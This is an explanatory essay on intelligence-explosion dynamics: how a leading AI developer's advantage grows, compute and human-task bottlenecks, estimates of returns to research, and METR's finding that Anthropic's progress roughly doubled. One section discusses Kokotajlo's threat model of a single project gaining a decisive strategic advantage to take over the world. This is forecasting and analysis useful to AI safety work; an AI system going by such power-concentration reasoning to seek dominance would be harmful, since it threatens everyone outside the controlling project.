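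The hyperbolic path cannot continue until efficiency becomes infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that AI systems improve in discrete rounds, each of which takes time to design, train and test. Efficiency can become infinite at a definite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, which the essay considers highly unlikely. If the rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

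This removes the infinity, but the gap still widens. If each round squared the level of efficiency, a developer would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It would be 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times as efficient as a follower one round behind. The essay lists a wider gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of AI improving itself.

### Kokotajlo's correction

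The two kinds of lead are easy to confuse, and Kokotajlo (2019) did so in one of the best-known arguments about AI takeovers, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progress sped up gradually, over several years. In his view, a technological lead of about 30 years was plausibly enough for domination during and after the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long. The project would only have to keep its lead for a few years, which it might do by hoarding its discoveries.

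Kokotajlo later judged that the last step contained a big mistake, because it treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in clock time. A project that starts with more ideas makes faster progress, so its lead in ideas tends to grow. But when everyone innovates ten times as fast, a stock of secrets that used to give a year's lead gives only about five weeks. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

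This assumes that nobody shares anything. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, those discoveries speed up both projects. The technological distance between them still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it nearly as hard to keep a three-year lead through such a period as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

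The correction weakens the claim that a project can keep a long lead in time. It leaves open whether a short lead is enough, and Kokotajlo still believed that the time needed for domination shrinks as progress accelerates. If what matters is how many more ideas the leader has, or how many times more efficient its algorithms are, its advantage grows when the lag stays constant and progress accelerates. The car analogy fits the hyperbolic path and the early part of an intelligence explosion, but not the power-law path, where percentage growth falls each year and the same three-second lag corresponds to a shrinking ratio.

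### The gap before it settles

The gap can be large for a while even if the long-run ratio is near 1. The leader automates its research first and works faster than the follower until the follower automates too.

In the example behind the power-law row, both developers triple their efficiency each year before automation. The follower stays six months behind throughout, so the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's starts at 1.7. When the leader gains unlimited AI labor, its research effort immediately rises fivefold. Over the next six months its efficiency grows 3.7-fold, while the follower's keeps growing at the old rate. By the time the follower reaches the same milestone, the ratio has risen to 3.7. It then declines, and falls below its original value between the first and second year, because the leader's percentage growth is already slowing while the follower is in the fast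 early part of its own acceleration.

Unlimited labor arriving in a day is an extreme assumption. In practice, the number of AI researchers would grow along with efficiency, which would make the peak lower and later. A higher research speed limit would raise the peak. If the leader also had more compute, the ratio would settle at κ^r instead of returning to 1.

A burst can also end for reasons unrelated to experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause what they call growth spurts. Some parts have limited room for improvement. For instance, if the code that runs a model's arithmetic on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. A leader that gets there first is up to twice as far ahead until the follower makes the same improvement.

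The temporary gap could be far larger if research is not capped at a low level. Tom Davidson, who wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, estimated in its online discussion that a six-month lag during a very fast software intelligence explosion would mean a roughly millionfold gap in effective compute. He thought this might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. With the λ and β used above, a millionfold gain in six months on fixed hardware would take about 56,000 times today's research effort. That is far beyond any limit derived from manufacturing, so Davidson's figure illustrates what a leader might gain if the bottleneck argument is wrong.

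Davidson added that once the software explosion fizzled out, countries that had been behind would have access to roughly equal AI. If building robots and factories then took many more years, they might still catch up. Kokotajlo replied that this could come too late, because he expects the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion. By the time a follower had almost equally good AI, the leader might already hold more than half of the world's productive capacity, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. Davidson agreed that a leader who got that far within six months could outgrow everyone else, but doubted that anyone can know whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion.

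## Experiments: how far thinking can replace compute

How large a lead can become depends heavily on σ, and there is very little direct evidence about its value in AI research. The first estimates come from Whitfill and Wu, who inferred σ from how much compute per researcher AI companies used as relative prices changed. For a company that minimizes its costs:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If the model is right, a plot of the two logarithms is a straight line with slope σ.

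### Estimates from four companies

The data consist of 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI's records, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They took wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Because they lacked data on research compute, they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024.

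With compute and labor as the two inputs, σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make them good substitutes, with no ceiling on research speed. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

x is 1 if an experiment has to be as large as the company's main training run, and 1,000 if researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of that size. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking alone would not speed up research.

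| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labor cost | 2.77 | 0.13 |

One of these results differs qualitatively from the others, although Whitfill and Wu describe them all as similar. With compute prices calculated differently, the first version gives 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a limit on research speed. The limit would be a factor of about 300 if s is 0.5, and a little under 30 if s is two-thirds. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

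### Why the two versions disagree

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per employee rose sharply. In the first version, this looks like companies easily substituting compute for researchers. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to the price of researchers because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies' staff grew relative to the number of experiments, but by much less than the change in prices, as one would expect if researchers and experiments were complements.

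The assumed one-third ratio makes the second result even weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the ratio essentially holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The regression has research compute per employee on the left side and training compute on the right as a control. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the control absorbs it, and the estimate of σ is the same as in a regression that relates headcount to relative prices and training compute. The −0.10 therefore shows only that headcount hardly varied with relative prices after controlling for training compute, and it contains no independent information about experiments.

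The first version has a related problem because it measures training compute per employee. AI companies enlarged their training runs partly because they had learned that larger models work better, and they would have done some of this even if chip prices had stayed the same. The regression doesn't control for the year, so the effect of growing confidence in scaling can be counted as a response to cheaper chips, which probably biases the estimate upward.

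Better data contradict the ratio itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest, which includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, was three to nine times as large as the final runs, rather than a third as large. This error would bias σ only if its factor changed over time, and Denain and Wu's figures can't establish whether it did because they cover only one period for each company.

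A σ of exactly zero is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent acceleration, most of which METR attributes to AI assistance, unless Anthropic had previously been short of labor rather than compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on σ inconclusive.

### What near-frontier experiments would mean for a race

If experiments have to grow with the models, extra chips improve the leader's algorithms only if it trains smaller models than its compute allows. Suppose both developers spend 20% of their research and training compute on final runs, within the range Denain and Wu found, and the leader has four times as much compute. If the leader trained models no larger than the follower's, it could run 4.75 times as many experiments. At r = 0.8, its algorithms would be 3.5 times as efficient. But because both developers would use the same training compute,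 the leader's effective compute would also be only 3.5 times the follower's. It would be 4 times the follower's if the leader used four times as much training compute instead.

More generally, if a developer spends a share f on final runs, its long-run effective compute is proportional to f^(1−r) · (1−f)^r. For r below 1, the best share is 1−r, or 20% at r = 0.8, however many chips the developer has. Rich and poor developers should therefore make the same split, and the richer one gains nothing by deviating from it. (If r is 1 or more, the formula recommends ever smaller training runs, which is not sensible advice for a company that has to release a useful model.)

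A leader could still gain by learning more from each experiment, which means raising x. With the same split of compute, the capability ratio tends to the ratio of the two developers' values of x, raised to the power r. If the leader needs runs only a tenth the size of its rival's to learn as much, it ends up 6.3 times as efficient at r = 0.8, and 16 times at r = 1.2. Skill at experimenting would then be a more valuable secret than most individual algorithms. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but the main dispute is whether abundant AI labor can raise it.

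### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. If a useful experiment costs 1% of that $500 million, or $5 million, the remaining $4.5 billion would pay for at most 900 experiments a year. By this rough estimate, Chan and colleagues' hypothetical workforce of 20 million AI researchers could run at most one experiment a year for every 22,000 researchers.

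Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, thinks those researchers could still achieve a lot with smaller, better-designed tests. He gives economic estimates equivalent to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87, which imply speed limits from about 2 to 100, but he thinks nearly all of them are too low for AI research.

Part of the reason is that talent seems to matter a lot. The note cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. At a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, the limit on research effort is 5, so a sixfold gain from human talent alone would exceed it. The comparison makes Davidson's case look slightly stronger than it is, because real companies already employ some of their best people, and eight guesses are not much evidence.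 Still, a gain that large is hard to reconcile with a very low limit.

Davidson also argues that AI has several routes to improvement, and a developer needs only one that isn't bottlenecked by compute. Besides better experiments, these routes include scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and organize its work) and training on data that models generate themselves. Each route may have its own σ, and the developer can choose the route with the most favorable value.

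Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who is more skeptical, accepts that some innovations may greatly improve models without more training compute. But he suspects they are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. An advocate of the explosion can answer that millions of AI researchers would search much harder than a few thousand people have. Neither argument shows how many such innovations exist.

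According to the growth equation, if research effort is at its limit and compute is fixed, x has to rise in proportion to A^(1/r) for algorithmic efficiency, A, to keep growing at a steady percentage rate. At r = 1.2, each tenfold gain in efficiency requires researchers to get 6.8 times as much out of the same experimental compute. If they start with runs at 1% of full scale, then after a hundredfold gain they must learn as much from runs at about 1/4,600 of full scale as they first did from runs at 1%. At r = 0.8, the runs would have to be about 1/32,000 of full scale. An explosion requires faster improvement than this, because the growth rate itself has to rise.

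Experiments also take time, and adding researchers may not shorten them. If researchers need the result of one run before they can design the next, progress is limited by how many runs they can do one after another in a year, even when they have plenty of chips.

### The abacus and the history of AI compute

The CES function treats compute and labor symmetrically, which led to an objection in the online discussion of Davidson's note. If there is a ceiling on what extra labor can achieve with fixed compute, there must also be one on what extra compute can achieve with fixed labor. Suppose an AI company had today's staff, but its only computer was a man with an abacus. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the function implies that an unlimited supply of modern chips would raise its research effort only fivefold, which is absurd.

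Davidson replied that the weights in that world would be far from equal. An extra researcher would add almost nothing without a computer, so compute would get almost all the weight. If the compute weight were 0.99, the ceiling on gains from compute would be about 46,000 instead of 5. Equal weights make sense only if neither input is extremely scarce. This seems roughly true today, since companies pay top researchers enormous salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

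The field's history is a bigger problem for a low σ. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while human research labor grew by only three or four. If the ratio of compute to labor rose 10,000-fold and σ was 0.7 throughout, spending on compute should have fallen about 50-fold relative to spending on labor. A company that now spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute would have spent 99% on it in 2012. But compute's share of AI companies' budgets has not steadily fallen as chips have become cheaper. Davidson agreed that this is a compelling objection to the model that uses raw compute as an input.

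The objection mostly doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by several orders of magnitude and may even have fallen. In that case, companies would have had to buy ever more chips just to keep running the same number. Anyone who believes in a strong bottleneck should therefore prefer this version of the argument, even though its only direct estimate is nearly worthless.

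But history also counts against the view that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier. On this view, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. A strict version of the view also implies that methods discovered at one scale are useless at the next. Some are, but developers still build their models on the transformer, a design from 2017.

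Two things weaken Forethought's argument. First, a few companies now own a much larger share of the world's chips, so the leading laboratories may have run as many experiments as before even as the world's total fell. Second, steady algorithmic progress is evidence of steady research success only if research caused it, and some of the measured gains may have come from using old ideas on larger computers.

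### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

By one influential estimate, language model training became 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions responsible for that gain. They trained small models of up to 29 million parameters and measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested made training these models only about eight times as compute-efficient.

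The gain from switching to the transformer grew with scale. Most earlier language models used a design called the LSTM, which needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, made up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

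Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic because it extends the results by about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or about 36,000-fold, respectively, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. The experiments also leave out reasoning training and most improvements in data. The evidence for scale-dependence is stronger than the evidence for the 88% figure, since the gap between the LSTM and the transformer widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

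The size of a developer's lead therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. The slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in transformer training compute. Suppose a leader and a follower both use transformers and have the same knowledge, but the leader has four times the training compute. The leader's effective compute is 4 times the follower's when measured in transformer compute, but 6.8 times when measured in the compute an LSTM would need for the same result.

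Limited compute also makes good ideas harder to recognize. When researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 as a way to save memory, they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. According to Epoch AI, its benefits became apparent only as models grew, and it is now a crucial optimization in many large ones. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer with millions of AI researchers and few chips would discard some of its best ideas and waste effort on others that fail at larger scale.

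Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between Davidson and James Tillman, covers this problem. It cites the transformer and the mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token) as breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues instead assumed that the mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale, using a figure from earlier literature that they did not test. If the design's benefit grows with scale, they understated how much past progress depended on large computers.

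Scale-dependent algorithms make training compute a separate bottleneck. Even a developer that could discover every good algorithm by pure thought would need large training runs to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and after that they don't help unless training compute grows too. If a leader and a follower both reach that point, each has capability T², so a leader with four times the follower's training compute is 16 times as capable by this measure, and further research doesn't change that ratio.

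Cunningham and colleagues also explain why this model may be too pessimistic about software. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithms that work best at large scale could support a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

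The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho considered scale-dependence and expected strong compute bottlenecks, but still gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40%.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Since historical data can't settle the matter, Ho and Whitfill called in 2025 for experiments. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate, and testing how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing both labor and compute across teams inside AI companies, using AI labor to make the trial cheaper. They also suggest an even cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,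 or both.

The three answers are in principle enough to calculate s, σ and λ, but a doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. The table shows research effort when labor increases and compute does not, with s = 0.5.

| σ | Twice the labor | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |

To find out whether labor and compute are strong complements or good substitutes, a manager would have to tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain, and the penalty for working in parallel shrinks that difference further. With 100 times the labor, the results in the two cases differ by a factor of 15. No company can give a team 100 times as many people, but it could give the team 100 times as many AI agents, which would make the trial more informative and cheaper.

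To show whether experiments have to grow with the models, a trial with random budgets would also need some teams to improve a small model and others a large one, all with the same experimental compute. A short trial would also measure σ before the teams had found methods that suit their new mix of inputs. As Ho and Whitfill note, testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

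No developer appears to have published such a trial by December 2026. The nearest measurement comes from a METR study (Cunningham et al., 2026) in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors initially achieved less per dollar, at about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speedup, but their returns diminished much less. The agents' spending covered their own inference and the chips for their experiments, so the study can't separate a shortage of compute from a shortage of good ideas.

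## Tasks still done by people, and the present strength of the feedback loop

People, like compute, can be a bottleneck in AI research. AI systems write most of the code at leading companies, but people still choose research directions and judge many of the results. As long as they do, a developer with plenty of chips and AI labor may have to wait for its staff.

### Two returns instead of one

Tadepalli models AI research as many small tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another.

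AI progress helps in two ways. More capable models raise α, and more efficient models do more work per chip on the tasks AI can already do. Neither is enough alone. If models only become more efficient, the automated tasks eventually cost almost nothing, but the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, which economists call the Baumol effect. If models only learn new kinds of task, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its total supply of AI labor never grows.

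Research therefore has two kinds of returns, both measured per doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI labor from a given stock of chips doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling imposed by tasks still done by people doubles. A software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how fast progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

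### How human tasks can widen a gap

If AI labor were unlimited, research effort could rise only to

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L counts only human researchers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between thinking and experiments. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61. If AI does 80% of the tasks, people can spend five times as long on each remaining one. Abundant work on the automated tasks also partly makes up for scarce work on the others, which multiplies output by another 12. The ceiling is then 62 times what the same staff could do without AI. At 90% automation, it is 366 times.

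If two developers have equal staff, and the leader has automated 90% of its research tasks and the follower 80%, the leader's ceiling is 5.9 times as high as the follower's. The table applies Tadepalli's formulas to these two developers, a comparison the paper does not make. It gives research effort as a multiple of what the staff could do without AI.

| AI labor per human researcher | Effort at 80% automation | Effort at 90% automation | Leader's advantage |
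|---|---|---|---|
| 10 researcher equivalents | 9.9 | 11 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 33 | 68 | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 | 52 | 207 | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | 59 | 315 | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 62 | 366 | 5.9 times |

With little AI labor, the extra automation hardly helps, because chips are still the scarce input. The advantage grows as AI labor becomes abundant, and it also depends heavily on σ. Over the range of σ that Tadepalli considers, from 0 to 0.83, the ratio of the two ceilings runs from 2 to 59.

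Scarce human labor gives an advantage to the developer that automates first, whereas scarce compute puts the same limit on research speed for two developers with equal chips, no matter who started first. The advantage ends once the follower automates the same tasks. But if the leader keeps automating, and its share of human-only tasks stays at half the follower's, its limit on research speed stays 5.9 times as high.

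### How strong the two returns are

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff. The efficiency figure, a 2.5-fold gain each year, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate that better algorithms yield a 3.2-fold annual cut in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other three estimates share the rest equally: training efficiency for language models, training efficiency for image recognition, and the part of language-model progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, which is only about 9% a year. Staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so estimated efficiency returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

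That is so close to 1 that the choice of data determines whether it is above or below. Without the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, it would be 1.26. If research inputs include experimental compute, which has grown faster than staff, it falls to 0.80.

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. To convert the horizon into a share of research work, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution, and fits it to tasks that METR timed people doing. On this fit, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left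 to people. Capability returns are then 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The margin above 1 is less secure than it looks, because only 15 of METR's timed tasks are longer than four hours. With a cutoff of one hour instead, capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and the work that people keep longest will probably lack both.

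Anthropic's own figures suggest slower automation than Tadepalli's baseline. The share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. The remaining share therefore fell by a quarter, whereas at Tadepalli's baseline rate it would have fallen by roughly 70%. Putting Anthropic's rate into the formula gives capability returns of 0.8 to 1. This is a rough check, because Anthropic's standard is stricter than succeeding half the time, and automation that has only just begun may speed up. But human tasks could be a tighter bottleneck than the baseline implies.

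Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. In 49% of them, both capability returns and efficiency returns exceeded 1. In 37% only capability returns did, in 7% only efficiency returns did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

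The model omits the compute needed for experiments. All of its chips run AI researchers, who never have to wait for test results. So the 49% is the share of simulations in which AI labor could sustain an explosion if experiments were never scarce. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgment than any person simply as more efficient.

### Other estimates of r

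Earlier work usually assumed that AI already did all the research, so it used a single return to research, r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, and concluded that it probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows, which implies an r above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation.

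Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates also includes one by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), based on computer chess.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli (efficiency returns) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the compute needed to run language models |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Efficiency gains in several areas of AI |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
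| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |

These numbers are not fully comparable. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate to allow for the compute that research needs and adjusted it for AI systems getting smarter, so the threshold for their estimate is 1. Ho and Whitfill made no such reduction, so the threshold for their estimates is 3 if σ between labor and compute is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight. Only the top of the range for language models exceeds 3.

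Davidson and Houlden also assume that σ is 1, which strongly affects their forecast. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labor. Their median guess is that this would make software progress eight times as fast. If σ were 0.7, with equal weights and λ at 0.75, even unlimited labor would make it only about 3.3 times as fast. Their 60% chance of an acceleration is therefore conditional on compute imposing no hard ceiling.

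### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, with people still doing part of the work. They describe it as a chain of elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

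There is almost no direct evidence on the middle term. One rough estimate uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Scores had risen 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56.

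Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research output rises by less than people's productivity, because labor is only one input. But the 9% is an average over a period when the effect was growing, so the latest models may add more per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but might soon become so.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a technology writer who draws on the same model, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with the factor of 1.7 between 9% and 15%. Discounting for compute can explain a gap of that size. If labor has a third of the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, so the loop would need to be about five times as strong.

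Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary almost as widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain from internal models at about 12 times. Self-reports are weak evidence, and none of these figures measures how much one extra point of capability adds.

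### A doubled pace at Anthropic

AI progress has accelerated at Anthropic, according to an assessment METR published in November 2026, although Naam had argued in September that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for capabilities were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

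The figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If its competitors really have sped up less, Anthropic's lead is growing quickly. Suppose effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, and a follower six months behind kept that pace while the leader progressed twice as fast, which means 144-fold growth a year. The ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's would rise from 3.5 to 42 in a year.

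The pace of progress can double without the loop sustaining itself. If the loop's strength is p, each 1% of progress causes a further p%, which causes more. With staff and compute growing at their old rates, the growth equation implies that the loop eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1−p). A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the pace without causing an explosion, and one of 0.56 raises it 2.3-fold. This takes time, and with λ at 0.75, a loop of 0.56 would need about 2.7 years to double the pace. Anthropic doubled its pace within about a year, so its loop may be stronger, unless something besides AI caused much of the initial speedup.

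According to Lorica, METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether experimental compute is becoming scarce. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is accurate, Anthropic believes its lead depends partly on methods its competitors lack.

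In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Whether measured progress carries over to research

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the dispute about what comes next is largely about how much of AI research resembles them. Before the assessment, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI would become central to AI development without causing a fast takeoff. Models are good at improving a single number, such as a training loss, but Lambert thinks the best researchers have the harder job of making many ideas work together. Adding agents and compute also increases repetition and waste. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more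 linear than exponential in hindsight. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the claim that friction cancels most of the gains, but it does not refute the claim about research judgment, because the index mostly measures the kind of task that Lambert agrees AI is mastering.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks that judgment matters less than Lambert supposes. Patel hosts an interview podcast about AI and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. That is a limitation in mathematics, where the goal is understanding, but AI companies mostly want methods that work, so persistent search and combining known ideas could bring them a lot of progress. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher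 Sholto Douglas says people could have invented two years earlier. Companies are already spending heavily on this kind of labor. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results, because a formal proof takes little compute to check, while a developer may need a large training run to find out whether a new method works. In Patel's own example, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it.

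## Data: what cannot be learned by thinking alone

AI systems have advanced quickly in mathematics partly because they can make up their own practice problems and check the answers. Most work doesn't allow this, so a developer with rapidly improving algorithms may still run short of training examples. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat data as a separate input to capability, alongside algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If data complements the other inputs, each further improvement in algorithms adds less capability until the developer gets more data.

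### Three kinds of data

Language models learn first from text that people have already written. Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), thinks the limited quantity and quality of this text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Developers can filter the text better, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that to be a one-time gain.

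In mathematics and coding, AI can generate data and check it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the method. A model writes many problems and keeps those whose answers pass a check, and later models train on them. Compute and AI labor can replace human examples here, though designing good tasks still takes expertise. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) for several frontier developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits this work and that rushing it produces "slop."

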